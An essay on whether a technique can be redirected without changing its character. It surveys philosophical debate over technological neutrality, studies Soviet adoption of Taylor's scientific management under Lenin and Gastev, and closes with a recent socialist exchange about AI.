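# Can a technique built for one purpose be redirected to another without changing its character?

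## What it means to say that a technique is neutral

The same knife can peel an apple or kill a person. Most people conclude that the knife is neither good nor bad, and that the praise or blame belongs to whoever is holding it. Philosophers call the general form of this view the neutrality thesis, which holds that a technique has no values of its own and that only its use can be good or bad. A technique here means a repeatable way of getting a result, including the equipment, procedure and organisation required.

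The neutrality thesis matters in practice because people use existing techniques for purposes their makers did not have in mind. A government adopts a rival's factory methods, or a hospital borrows a technique from a weapons laboratory, and someone usually says that it is only a tool. If so, a new owner or aim is enough to change the technique's purpose, but otherwise it may retain part of the old one.

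Few philosophers have defended the thesis at length. In *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), Costa and Andrade reject it but credit the American philosopher Joseph Pitt with its best defence. Pitt's 2014 essay took its title from the slogan that guns don't kill, people kill. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, quotes Pitt: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." An artefact is an object made for a purpose, such as a bridge or a gun.

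Pitt argues that if an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to observe them in it, and that they cannot. He finds the clearance height on a road bridge's blueprint among many other figures, and asks how anyone could tell that this one is a value and the depth of the roadbed is not. He finds bricks and pavement in the road itself, and asks what the values weigh. He allows that engineers trade cost against safety whenever they choose how to cast a ceiling, but he thinks this point is trivial and tells us nothing about technology in particular, because people bring values to every decision they make.

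### The case for neutrality

*When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) sets out the best general argument that techniques are neutral, then attacks it. An invention has no effect on the world until somebody uses it or reacts to the chance that somebody will. If the user knows what the effect will be and wants it, her preferences are decent when the effect is good and vicious when it is bad. If she does not know, the result comes from her ignorance. These are the only cases, and in both the user accounts for the outcome. The argument does not depend on the features of any particular device, so it applies to all of them, even the Nazi gas chambers. A defender can grant that the gas chambers had no innocent use and reply that only vicious people would have built them.

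*Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects several everyday examples used to illustrate neutrality, including Noam Chomsky's remark that a hammer can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry gives the example of GPS, which she says began as an aid to launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. GPS was redirected to a new purpose, apparently without changing.

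*All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial* (Iba, 2014) extends the thesis from tools to techniques. Iba pictures the world as a map of possible situations with routes between them. A technology adds a route, as a tunnel does, or removes one. The goals come entirely from people, who take the routes that lead where they want to go. Iba concedes that a new route to an old goal has its own drawbacks and side effects, and this concession will matter more than the claim that technology is neutral.

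Heyndels points out that philosophers on both sides usually read the neutrality thesis as a claim of necessity, that no artefact could ever embody a moral value. One clear counterexample would refute it, but would show only that some artefacts carry values. Hammers, for example, may still be neutral. So even if Pitt is wrong about the thesis, anyone who wants to redirect a particular technique still has to examine it to find out whether it is neutral.

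### Designs that settle a dispute and systems that need a social order

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished designs that settle an issue in a community from systems that seem to need a certain arrangement of power.

Winner's famous example of a settled issue is a set of road bridges on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He says the planner Robert Moses had them built low so that twelve-foot buses, and the poor and black passengers who rode in them, could not use his parkways to reach the beach. Later writers have disputed this history, which may be false even though a lot of philosophy now relies on it.

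A better example is the foundry of Cyrus McCormick II, who made reaping machines in Chicago. In the mid-1880s he spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But unskilled men could work them, and McCormick was fighting the skilled moulders who had organised the union. He gave the machines up after three years, by which time the union had been destroyed.

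A technique can concentrate an industry without anyone intending it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could justify buying one, and breeders had to produce a harder, less tasty tomato to withstand it. The number of growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s some thirty-two thousand jobs had disappeared. Winner reports that even people who studied the controversy closely concluded that the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

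Winner's example of the other kind, a system that needs a certain social order, comes from the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who held that more nuclear power must push a society towards authoritarian rule. Winner thought claims of this sort more troublesome and worded them cautiously, writing that such systems "appear to require, or to be strongly compatible with" particular political relationships. The difference matters to a new owner, because a technique that requires a strict hierarchy brings the hierarchy with it, whatever he intends, while he can try to run one that is merely compatible with hierarchy some other way. Sometimes he can also choose a different version of the same machine, as with the two systems of automatic machine tools that Winner mentions from David Noble's history of automation.

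### Values in materials and in functions

Miller answers Pitt's demand to be shown the values by proposing a test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a function laden with that value, the function needs certain physical features to work well, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. High bars that divide a city bench into single seats are the sort of case he has in mind, because they are there to stop homeless people from lying down. Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so an artefact that fails it may still carry values of some other sort.

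The test implies, though Miller does not say so, that a feature only the old purpose could justify is a burden with no benefit under a new one. In a foundry with no union to break, for example, McCormick's machines would only have made bad castings at a high cost.

Miller replies to Pitt's complaint that all this is trivial by arguing that artefacts last. A low bridge from Moses's time stays low even though attitudes to race in America have changed a great deal since. (Miller takes Winner's history as true for the sake of argument.) Rebuilding is often nearly impossible. To make the New York subway accessible to disabled people, engineers would have to dig much of it up again and move the water, power and communication lines around it. Old software is similarly hard to change because the people who knew why each line was there have left.

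Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but finds his argument for it weak. A defender of neutrality can accept that only a readable, well-placed sign warns drivers of danger and still insist that the metal itself is neutral. Heyndels thinks the more basic mistake is treating an artefact as a lump of matter. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but judging that the hammer is broken requires knowing its function, which ordinary research can establish. Historians establish what a designer intended, and sociologists find functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's part in holding a group together. If people can discover intentions and effects and judge them morally, then they can discover the values too.

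Heyndels also distinguishes the purpose a designer intends for an artefact from the purposes its users give it. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but killing became one of the reasons people kept making it. The value an artefact embodies can therefore change, even if nobody alters its material. If an artefact began with a blameworthy function but most of its later uses are praiseworthy, Heyndels would say that it now embodies a different value.

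This gives some limited help to anyone who wants to redirect a technique. Heyndels offers a way to judge an object by its history of use. Miller is concerned with what the object keeps doing, and a low bridge remains low even if its history leads us to judge it favourably. Both write mainly about artefacts in the narrow sense. Heyndels suspects that neutrality is much harder to defend once "technology" includes the organisation and people around the hardware, as "technique" does here.

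### Cheaper options

Morrow's own argument against neutrality doesn't require objects to have values in them. He argues that an invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes time and effort as well as money. His example is Iris, who loves musical theatre and lives three hours from New York. Let B be what a Broadway show is worth to her, L what a local show is worth, t the hours of travel to New York and back, and c the cost to her of each hour. She goes to Broadway when B − ct > L. With invented numbers of B = 10, L = 6 and c = 1, six hours of travel reduce the value of going to Broadway to 4, so she doesn't go. If a fast train cuts the travel to two hours, the value rises to 8 and she goes. The train changes her choice by lowering the cost of the trip, without changing her tastes.

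This is usually harmless, but Morrow describes two situations in which it leads to a bad result that nobody wants. In the first, a fishing community that could hardly empty a large fishery with traditional gear can easily do so with industrial gear. Once enough boats are taking too much, a skipper who holds back loses income and saves no fish, and everybody ends up worse off than before the gear arrived. The second involves one person at a time. People give too much weight to rewards that come soon, and television made an immediate reward much easier to get than the rewards of learning an instrument or going to a community meeting.

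Morrow rejects the objection that these people do have a vice, selfishness in one case and impatience in the other, because we do not condemn people for ordinary self-interest or ordinary impatience. Even if these were vices, he adds, nearly everyone has them, and blaming them is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's sensitivity to poison. The legal scholar John Danaher, in a commentary published by the IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), is less sure. A fisherman who understands how overfishing works, and overfishes anyway, seems to him to deserve some blame. Danaher is probably right about this, but the thesis still fails, because the gear changed what the fisherman did whether or not he is to blame. Danaher also notes that the effect can be good, as when technology that makes monitoring cheap makes it easier to hold people to a fishing quota.

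A technique that makes something easier to do makes it easier for everyone who has access to the technique. This matters for redirection because when one user adopts the technique for a better purpose, it remains just as easy for everyone else to do what they could do before.

### Ambivalence and autonomy

Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, distinguishes four claims in the word "neutral". The first is that a tool is indifferent to the ends it serves. The second is that it is indifferent to political systems, so a steam turbine is the same under capitalism and socialism (Lenin assumed something like this when he called for the Taylor system in Soviet factories). The third is that it rests on true statements about cause and effect, which hold in every society. The fourth is that it can be judged by the same standard, efficiency, everywhere. A person can accept some of these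 claims without accepting the others. For example, the physics of the turbine may well be universal while the organization of the factory around it is local and political.

Feenberg contrasted two established theories of technology. According to the instrumental theory, technology is neutral, and a society may limit a technique out of respect for other values, at a loss of efficiency, but does not transform it. Martin Heidegger and the French writer Jacques Ellul held the substantive theory, and Ellul claimed that technique "has become autonomous". On this view, efficient methods spread into every part of life in all modern societies, whatever their ideology, and people adjust their ends to fit. Feenberg illustrated this with fast food. It succeeds as a way of taking in calories, but the family meal, which did more than feed people, loses its place without anyone deciding that it should.

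If Ellul is right, redirecting a technique is largely pointless, since technique sets the direction. Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, objected that Ellul's approach seems to explain so much that it explains nothing, and that it treats technology as if it were a person. The objection is sound against the theory as a whole, because whatever a society does with a machine, a reader of Ellul can call it adjustment to technique. It doesn't defeat the smaller claim that a particular technique obliges its users to do a particular thing, which can be tested against evidence. Oberdiek also noticed that people who believe technology is autonomous and people who believe tools are neutral oddly agree that scientists and engineers bear little moral responsibility for what they invent.

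Feenberg objects that both theories leave people only the choice of accepting technology as it is or rejecting it. His alternative, called ambivalence, is that the interests behind a technology shape its design, but other people can redesign it to serve other interests. This view draws on Karl Marx, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* recounts, did not condemn the steam engine or the spinning mill for the vices of the society that ran them. Feenberg shares the hope that such machines can serve other interests, but thinks they must be redesigned to do so. *Technical politics*, a study of his thought, treats ambivalence as fundamental to his understanding of technology.

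Of these positions, ambivalence bears most directly on redirection, because it predicts that a new purpose will need a new design. But if a redirected technique keeps doing harm, its defenders can always say that the redesign did not go deep enough. To make ambivalence testable, they have to name in advance the part that must change.

### Four ways to keep the same character

Iba thinks that only people hold values and Morrow denies that technology is neutral, but both accept that a technique has drawbacks and side effects of its own. This report therefore doesn't need to settle whether artefacts contain values. The character of a technique is what it does, what it requires and what side effects it has, whoever uses it. Even someone who fully agrees with Pitt can ask whether that character stays the same when the technique's purpose changes.

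To say that a technique can be redirected "without changing its character" can mean, among other things, that it operates in the same way for both purposes. A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals in the same way for a soldier and for a courier. People who call a technique neutral usually mean this, and it is often true.

Saying that a redirected technique keeps its character can mean that it still requires the same money, skill, materials, scale and chain of command. If California's small tomato growers had formed a cooperative and bought a harvester, the machine would have cut and shaken the plants in the same way. It would still have cost more than $50,000 and needed the hard tomato and enough land to pay for itself.

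The imagined cooperative avoids one side effect of the real harvester, because the small farms survive, but the hand-pickers still lose their jobs. Carroll Pursell, a historian of technology quoted on an Aberystwyth University page, warned that good and bad effects can't be separated like white and black marbles, since saving labour also destroys jobs.

Finally, a technique may affect the people who use it, though the evidence for this is mostly testimony. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role and felt as if he were carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the memoir of Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, found the power intoxicating, and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. An essay from Santa Clara University describes the effect in terms of habit, arguing that having a gun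 doesn't compel anyone to kill but can incline its owner to act in certain ways. Miller's experience suggests that the setting matters as much as the object, so a new purpose may or may not remove this effect. The effect is also the easiest to overlook, because the people who decide to redirect a technique are often not the people who work with it all day.

A technique may pass one of these tests and fail another. The cooperative's harvester passes the tests for operation and requirements, but its results on side effects are mixed. Anyone who says that a technique has kept or lost its character should say which test they are applying.

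### Dual use, and three terms from AI

Part of this problem is usually called dual use, the capacity of the same knowledge, material or system to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. Export control officials use it more narrowly, for anything with both a civilian and a military use. Righetti and Boulanin prefer a broad sense that covers any harmful secondary use the developers did not intend. One of their examples is Betaflight, open-source software for flying small multi-rotor aircraft, which Ukrainian drone makers now use in kamikaze drones.

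Discussions of dual use are mostly about techniques built for a good purpose and redirected to a bad one. A technique can also be redirected to a safer purpose, but it can still be turned to a harmful one afterwards. Righetti and Boulanin argue that how easily someone could misuse the result depends on how mature the work is, who can get it, and how much skill and effort it takes to adapt. A finished software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper.

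A language model is an artificial intelligence program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. By predicting repeatedly, it can write prose, answer questions, produce computer code and operate other software.

An objective is the quantity that an algorithm or trained model is meant to increase or decrease, such as the number of minutes people spend on a website. Engineers can often replace the objective and leave most of the system unchanged, which makes this look like the clearest case of redirection. But the objective is usually a stand-in for what they want, and a new one can be as poor a stand-in as the old one.

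After a language model has learned from text, developers can train it further to shape how it behaves, which is called post-training. They give the model examples of good answers, or score its answers and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Post-training can also teach new skills, and a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to carry it out.

When someone moves a technique from one purpose to another, there are four things to find out. The first is what they carried over, which may be the whole apparatus or only a principle or a piece of equipment. The second is what they had to alter. There is a good case for the neutrality thesis if they altered nothing, but if they altered nearly everything, it is doubtful that they redirected the technique at all. The third is which effects persisted under the new purpose, both for the people who used the technique and for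 everyone else. The fourth is whether somebody could turn the technique back to its first use, or to a harmful one, and what that would take.

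## Scientific management in Soviet Russia

In April 1918, about six months after his party took power, Vladimir Lenin called on Russians to study and teach the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer. Five years earlier he had described them as a scientific way of sweating workers. He now thought a socialist state could keep the efficiency without the exploitation. The Soviet case is a good test of the neutrality thesis because the people who adopted the technique had previously opposed it and published their objections.

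### How Taylor's system works

Taylor had been a skilled worker before he became an engineer and manager, and he rose to prominence in the 1890s as a reformer of machine shops. Bailes (1977) describes his procedure in *Alexei Gastev and the Soviet Controversy over Taylorism, 1918-24*. An observer chooses a job and a good, fast man to do it, and divides the job into separate operations. He times each operation with a stopwatch on several occasions, adds up the averages and makes some allowance for error. He removes unnecessary operations and gives others to a specialist, so that a man who uses a cutting tool, for example, no longer sharpens it himself. The total is the normal time for the job.

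Taylor believed that every job had one best method, and that an outside expert should find it. Under his system, staff in a planning office therefore decided how to do the work instead of the worker. They gave him a written card with his instructions and his task for the day, and checked what he had done against written reports.

Piece rates supply the incentive. A worker who reaches the norm earns the standard rate for each piece, a faster one earns a premium, and a slower one earns less for every piece. Suppose the norm is ten pieces, and the rate is ten cents a piece for workers who reach it and eight cents for those who don't. A worker who makes nine pieces earns 72 cents and one who makes ten earns a dollar, so the tenth piece adds 28 cents to his pay.

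Taylor's favourite illustration was the loading of pig iron, crude iron cast in heavy bars, at the Bethlehem Steel works in Pennsylvania. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) he reported that each labourer carried about 12½ tons a day up a plank into a railway wagon and earned $1.15. Taylor calculated that a first-class man could load about 47½ tons. He chose a man he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85, and had a supervisor tell him when to lift, walk and rest. By Taylor's account, Schmidt loaded the 47½ tons, so the company got nearly four times as much iron from him for about 60 per cent more pay.

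In 1974, the historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared this story with the surviving records and concluded that Taylor had heavily embellished it. The political scientist Judith Merkle likewise finds in *Management and Ideology* that real gains were already hard to tell from faked ones in his first experiments. This mattered later in Russia, where managers came under pressure to match such results.

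### Lenin separates the science from the brutality

Lenin's 1913 article was about who gained and who lost from scientific management. Devinatz (2003), in *Lenin as Scientific Manager Under Monopoly Capitalism, State Capitalism, and Socialism*, quotes its account, in which the capitalist cuts his costs by half or more and the workers get a pay rise at first, but hundreds of them lose their jobs. Those who remain work four times as hard until they have no strength left, and then the employer throws them out.

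In a second article, in 1914, Lenin repeated the complaint and added that capitalists applied Taylor's methods only inside each factory, leaving the distribution of labour across society in disorder. He argued that Taylor was unknowingly preparing for the day when workers' committees would run all production. Organised workers could then, he wrote, cut their hours by three quarters and be four times better off.

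Merkle found more interest than hostility in the notebooks Lenin kept in 1916 while preparing a book on imperialism. Lenin copied out long extracts from Taylor and put exclamation points by the statement that the system took two to four years to install. He also read Frank Gilbreth, an American who filmed workers and tried to simplify their movements, whereas Taylor had tried to speed them up. French socialists who bitterly opposed Taylor had accepted Gilbreth's version in 1914. Lenin noted beside one of Gilbreth's articles that it was an excellent example of technical progress under capitalism leading towards socialism.

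"The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government", which Lenin published in April 1918, described the Taylor system as combining the "refined brutality of bourgeois exploitation" with great scientific achievements in analysing movements, removing the useless ones and keeping accounts. Lenin blamed the brutality on the owners, who took most of the gain and discarded worn-out workers. If workers controlled the state, he argued, they could take the gain themselves as goods and free time, so Russia should learn the system and adapt it to its own ends. He wanted the government's decree on labour discipline to mention Taylor by name, to invite American engineers, and to set lower norms while people were short of food.

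This argument depends on distinguishing the system's brutality from its science, and Lenin didn't explain how to do that. In the same pamphlet, he called for trials of piece-work, the part of the system that Western trade unions had fought hardest. He treated piece-work as technique, although it determines how much workers earn and how hard they must work for it.

Lenin's opponent David Riazanov, who spoke for the trade unions, begged his comrades not to make a mistake that workers in the West had spent years trying to avoid. The Left Communists, a faction of Lenin's own party, warned that labour discipline under capitalist-style managers would reduce the initiative of the working class without raising output much. Lenin answered that capitalist management is not capitalism if it only organises the work and workers' commissars "watch the manager's every step". He admitted that the policy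 was a step back, but thought it was the only way to reach socialism.

The most thorough objection came from Alexander Bogdanov, a Marxist theorist and an old rival of Lenin's. *Soviet Taylorism Revisited* (Sochor, 1981) summarises his 1913 pamphlet. He argued that because Taylor set his norms by the best workers, the system would divide the working class into heroes and supposed idlers. Endless repetition would also dull the minds that advanced industry needed, and the many timekeepers and overseers might cancel out the gain in output. After the revolution Bogdanov went further and argued that the achievements of capitalism were not free of values, so political control alone would not be enough. Workers would have to rework those achievements from their premises before they could use them.

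### Krupskaya's case for the workers

Nadezhda Krupskaya, a teacher and revolutionary married to Lenin, tried to explain what workers could gain from Taylor's system. Krupskaya (1921) accepted in *Taylor's System and Organization* that workers had been right to fight it. The system raised the intensity of their labour as well as its productivity, and Taylor had designed the wages so that the extra effort benefited the employer. But she thought workers had resisted because the factories belonged to somebody else, and that under Soviet rule they had every reason to want industry to grow.

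Krupskaya also proposed a real change to the method. Taylor wanted everyone in management to understand and support his reforms, but he left out the workers, because an owner could hardly rely on the people he was exploiting. She wanted the whole workforce to learn the theory and practice of efficient work and to apply the methods itself.

Most of her article was about offices. She described a government department with ten employees and no clear division of duties, where two people are overwhelmed and the other eight don't know what they should be doing. The head decides he is short of staff and hires ten more people, but the work doesn't improve. She argued that written duties, written instructions and regular checks would fix this and let less qualified people do useful work. Employees might welcome these changes, since few people like being overworked while their colleagues wait for orders.

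The case is weaker for the factory. Krupskaya assumed that the revolution had ended exploitation, so any gain in output would reach the workers in some form. But the state could spend the gain on new steelworks or an army and leave wages unchanged. Her argument depends on workers having some power over that decision, and she didn't say what would give them that power.

### The institute and the league

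The two best-known Soviet organisations promoting efficient work disagreed about how much of Taylor's system had to change. Aleksei Gastev, who ran the Central Institute of Labour, thought it needed very little change. He had been a metalworker, a union official and a popular poet of factory life, and in 1917 and 1918 he helped persuade the metalworkers' union to accept piece rates. He set up the institute in 1920 with trade union backing, and Lenin asked the finance commissar to find money for it.

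Gastev's researchers began with one of the simplest jobs in a metal shop, striking a chisel with a hammer. They measured the movement, removed wasted effort and turned the result into a lesson. Sochor describes a course of three to six months in which recruits learned the basics of a trade with standard tools at a standard workplace, following detailed instructions under continuous supervision. At first Gastev wanted to train instructors who would return to the factories as examples to the rest, and he had about a hundred by the end of 1923. The methods spread, and Bailes cites a later Soviet estimate that nearly a million workers had been trained with them by 1938.

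Platon Kerzhentsev, a communist journalist, founded the Time League in 1923 as a protest against the institute. Its members campaigned against wasted time in all areas of life. Kerzhentsev recommended appointment books, fewer meetings, fixed times for ending them, and speeches of five to ten minutes. One of the League's guidelines told members to replace "sometime" with "on 15 October, at 20.35 hours". Some local cells stamped penalties for latecomers, and others ran an especially popular campaign against queues.

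The League reached many more people than the institute did in those years. Kerzhentsev claimed 25,000 members within its first year, though Bailes reports a claim of 20,000 for early 1924. By the end of 1924 it had about 800 cells, but only a fifth were attached to enterprises, while 35 per cent were in state institutions and a quarter in universities. The League claimed to speak for workers against Gastev, but it mostly organised officials, students and soldiers.

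Gastev and Kerzhentsev disagreed partly about where to start. Gastev wanted to perfect one operation in one workshop and extend the result to the rest of the factory by administrative order, without long discussions. Kerzhentsev wanted general standards for the whole of society, and thought that workers should help make them. He predicted that Gastev's instructors would become aristocrats of the working class, and he objected to the belief that only money would win workers over. He and his allies also opposed setting norms by stopwatch alone, which they called an exploitative borrowing from Taylor. They wanted higher productivity without more intense labour.

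Gastev regarded such concerns as secondary. He had written in 1919 that modern industry would have essentially the same structure under imperialism or socialism, and that it would make workers so uniform that they could be identified by letters and numbers. His view was closer to Ellul's than to that of the defenders of neutrality, although he welcomed what Ellul feared. Bogdanov replied that this was a vision of the barracks, and suspected that an elite of engineers would run it.

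The Communist Party settled the matter at a conference in March 1924. Of the 383 delegates, 87 per cent were white-collar employees or intellectuals and a tenth were workers. Valerian Kuibyshev, the senior party official who presided, openly favoured the institute, and the delegates endorsed its training methods and bonus pay. They also resolved that Soviet workers could work more intensively wherever they lagged behind workers in capitalist countries. This rejected the one limit on the method that Kerzhentsev's side had asked for, though the delegates hoped to raise intensity through better movements, proper breathing and adequate rest, without sweatshop conditions.

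Kerzhentsev lost partly because his side had no rival method. As Sochor points out, they called Taylorism a product of capitalism but didn't propose a different work process or different relations of authority in the workshop, and mostly wanted to extend Taylorist principles to everything else. Their case gives little support to Feenberg's idea of ambivalence, because they demanded a redesign they couldn't describe.

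### For socialism or for the transition

Lenin died in January 1924, and scholars still disagree about how long he meant scientific management to last. In *The taylorization of Vladimir Ilich Lenin*, Scoville (2001) argued that Lenin's views on it changed dramatically between 1913 and 1918 because Taylor's claim to have made a science of work fitted the Marxist claim to scientific socialism. On this reading, Lenin came to see scientific management as a necessary feature of a socialist state.

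Devinatz disputes both that Lenin changed his view and the conclusion Scoville drew from it. He argues that Scoville overlooked Lenin's 1914 article, in which Lenin already looked forward to workers using the method. Sochor had made much the same point about Lenin's consistency twenty years earlier. In 1918, Lenin called Russia's economy state capitalism under a workers' government, a stage on the way to socialism, and he defended Taylorism and piece-work as measures for that stage. He later allowed peasants to trade for profit, also as a temporary measure, and nobody concludes that he wanted private trade under full socialism. Devinatz thinks that Lenin might have left the future of Taylorism to the unions and the workers' councils.

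Devinatz is right about the continuity. His claim about a halfway stage is harder to accept, because in the 1914 article Lenin describes a time when the working class has taken over all social production and uses its own committees to rationalise all social labour. That sounds much more like socialism than a halfway stage. Devinatz himself says only that the question is open.

Even if Lenin meant the measure to be temporary, he named no date or condition for ending it, and no body with the power to end it. The unions were the obvious body to hold that power, but in 1920 Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, argued that workers no longer needed independent unions to protect them, since the state was now their own. He wanted to conscript labour and run industry on military lines, and he said openly that this had much in common with Taylorism. The party drew back from that plan in 1921,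 but it did not restore the unions' independence.

### What happened in the factories

Merkle argues that Taylorism went deep into Soviet industry and took a monstrous form. An American consultant, Walter Polakov, drew up the first Five Year Plan on Gantt charts, the bar charts of tasks against time that one of Taylor's followers had devised. Officials extended piece-work to almost every kind of job. In 1935 the government began to celebrate Aleksei Stakhanov, a miner who had cut fourteen times the normal amount of coal in a shift, and pressed other workers to break records too. Officials said that workers had started this movement themselves, but Merkle says that American workers in Soviet factories recognised it as the speed-up that their unions at home had taught them to resist. Gastev took charge of training for the movement in 1936.

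The political scientist Don Van Atta took the opposite view in his 1986 article *Why Is There No Taylorism in the Soviet Union?* Much of Merkle's own evidence supports him. Taylor's norms were supposed to come from careful study of the job, but Soviet planners sent down exaggerated quotas, and party managers risked being shot for sabotage if they missed them. Merkle describes factories that put machine repair on piece-work. A clerk set a time for repairing each part, usually without understanding the work, and earned a bonus for setting a shorter one. When mechanics went to reassemble the machine, vital parts were often missing because hungry workers had sold them for food. Other workers could not earn enough to live on if they stopped to oil their machines.

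The car plant at Gorky, which the Soviet government had modelled on Henry Ford's factories, had an assembly line by 1931, but no two vehicles on it were of the same type. At a steel plant in Nikopol, an engineer obeyed an order to set a production record by putting the best workers, tools and materials into a single shift. That shift beat its quota by 8 per cent, but the other two lost more than it gained. As Merkle says, Taylor would have objected to the order as strongly as the engineer did.

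Some of these stories come from disillusioned foreigners and from a Soviet engineer who later defected, so they are better evidence that such things happened than of how often they did. They still suggest an answer to the dispute. Lenin had hoped to adopt Taylor's science without the brutality, but many factories did the opposite. Soviet factories widely adopted Taylor's incentives and control from above, but seldom did the patient study of work that was meant to justify them. Gastev's training courses were the main exception.

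Merkle argues that Taylor's system never had reliable internal limits. In the United States, culture, government and organised labour restrained it from outside, but the Soviet state removed the corresponding limits. Piece rates fell below what a worker needed for a decent life, and legal penalties made matters worse. Arriving twenty minutes late could mean forced labour. Bailes similarly concludes that Soviet advocates of scientific management gained control of the unions in the 1920s, whereas American managers never gained control of theirs.

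This counts against Lenin's reasoning in particular. He expected the change of ownership to make the method safe, but his party also used ownership by a workers' state to justify taking away the unions' power to resist it, a justification no private employer had. Taylorism was not solely to blame for what followed, however. Merkle herself warns against exaggerating its influence, since the tsars had already governed the economy by command, and war, hunger and Stalin's police would have made any system of factory work harsher.

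### Braverman on planning and doing

*Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), by the American Marxist Harry Braverman, contains the best-known argument that a new owner could not have changed the character of Taylor's methods. In the older crafts, a worker knew the job and decided how to do it. Taylor's managers collect that knowledge, turn it into rules kept in the planning office, and give the worker instructions for one small step at a time. The employer can then hire someone for lower wages, and the worker loses his skill and the bargaining power that came from being hard to replace. None of these steps depends on who owns the factory, so Braverman thought that the Soviet Union had copied the capitalist division of labour along with the machinery.

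In *A técnica como forma de radicalização da luta de classes*, the Brazilian sociologist Henrique Amorim (2012) argues that the split between planning and doing became deeper after the revolution because party-appointed managers now held the knowledge of the work. Lenin had expected simpler and faster work to give people time to help run the state, but Amorim finds that this participation never happened.

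One reply is that people can't lose a skill they never had. Sochor notes that Taylor was trying to stop experienced American workers from holding back output, whereas Soviet managers faced village recruits who could barely read and had never worked to a clock. A peasant gained skill from three months at one of Gastev's benches. Bogdanov had foreseen this in 1913, when he allowed that Taylorism might be progressive in a poor country with plenty of unskilled labour.

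The reply is a good answer to the claim that Taylorism de-skills workers everywhere, at least for the first generation in a factory, but it does little to answer Braverman's point about control. The new metalworker knew more than his father had, but somebody else still decided how he should hold the chisel and how many strokes he should make. Bogdanov thought workers could have the skill without the subordination if they took turns directing a job and carrying it out. The Soviet government never tried this on any scale, so the Soviet record can't show whether it would have worked.

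### The same argument about AI

Socialists have recently had a version of this dispute about artificial intelligence. It began with *Socialism After AI*, an essay in The Ideas Letter by Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry. Morozov argues that socialists treat technology, from railways to language models, as neutral equipment that will do good once better institutions own it. He acknowledges that Braverman, Feenberg and David Noble, the historian of automation, rejected this view. But he thinks socialists forget that criticism when they design whole economies, and again assume that a different class will use the same technology better.

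Morozov argues that a language model is shaped by the business that made it. Companies train it on text they gathered cheaply, tune it to sound plausible and charge for access by the amount used. They chose to present it as a conversation partner rather than something like a library because this encourages attachment. He also argues that people form new values by using such a system. Nobody voted on how talking to machines should change teaching or friendship, and people are working it out as they go. A government that first decides what it values and then instructs the machine to comply will therefore always be behind the values people are forming.

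Morozov's main target is the economic historian Aaron Benanav, who starts from the fact that capitalism pursues profit and Soviet-style socialism pursued gross output, each to the neglect of everything else. Benanav proposes an economy with several aims, such as sustainability, free time and good work. Firms would use a points currency that they could not turn into private wealth, and elected Investment Boards would decide which large projects to fund. Morozov objects that the boards would reduce values to a checklist. He would rather have many cities, cooperatives and movements build their own AI systems and find out what the systems are good for.

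In *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, Benanav replied that he had never treated technology as neutral, since the technologies people adopt change their habits and ambitions. He objected that somebody has to pay for Morozov's proposal. In his example, a school may freely try out existing AI tools, but a new system for the whole district might cost 20 or 30 million points of an annual education budget of 100 million. Other projects would then go unfunded, and someone must decide which. He wants elected boards to choose publicly between rival projects and to revise their choices as people learn what they value.

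The literary scholar Leif Weatherby criticised both men. According to The Ideas Letter, he sees AI as the product of a century in which mathematicians, economists and engineers built capitalist decision-making into machines. He therefore thinks AI is better suited to replacing executives than manual workers, because chief executives and boards combine data into decisions, which AI does with growing efficiency. He isn't recommending this as a policy. Taylor took decisions away from workers and gave them to a planning office, and Weatherby expects AI to take over that office's work. Gastev had looked forward to something similar in 1919, when he wrote that machines would one day manage living people.

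In his rejoinder, Morozov accuses Benanav of misrepresenting him and says his own questions were about strategy and desire, "not institutional plumbing". He argues that capitalism now wins support by promising people more power to act and create, and that socialists have to offer more of this. He still holds that people can discover the purposes of AI only by using it.

Benanav's argument about money is stronger, because city-scale experiments need a budget and Morozov doesn't say who would set it. The Soviet case also supports Benanav on the need for open conflict over such choices, since the method did most harm after the party had silenced the people who objected to it. But the case supports Morozov too. Soviet leaders publicly debated Taylorism in newspapers and at conferences, and most of those who took part already measured success by output. If a technology has shaped what all the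 members of a board want, they may vote freely and still choose more of the same.

### What the Soviet state kept and changed

The Soviet state adopted Taylor's practice of dividing up jobs, his prescribed methods, his piece rates and his belief that experts should plan the work of others. It also imported American engineers and their charts. Except in Gastev's laboratories, it was much less consistent in adopting the careful measurement that Taylor recommended.

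Lenin's argument required changing only who received the gain, which the change of ownership was supposed to achieve. In practice, officials turned a method for getting more out of experienced workers into a course for beginners, and extended a system for single factories to a national plan. They left authority in the workshop much as Taylor had designed it. Krupskaya's proposal that all workers study and apply the method would have changed this, but the 1924 conference preferred Gastev's trained instructors.

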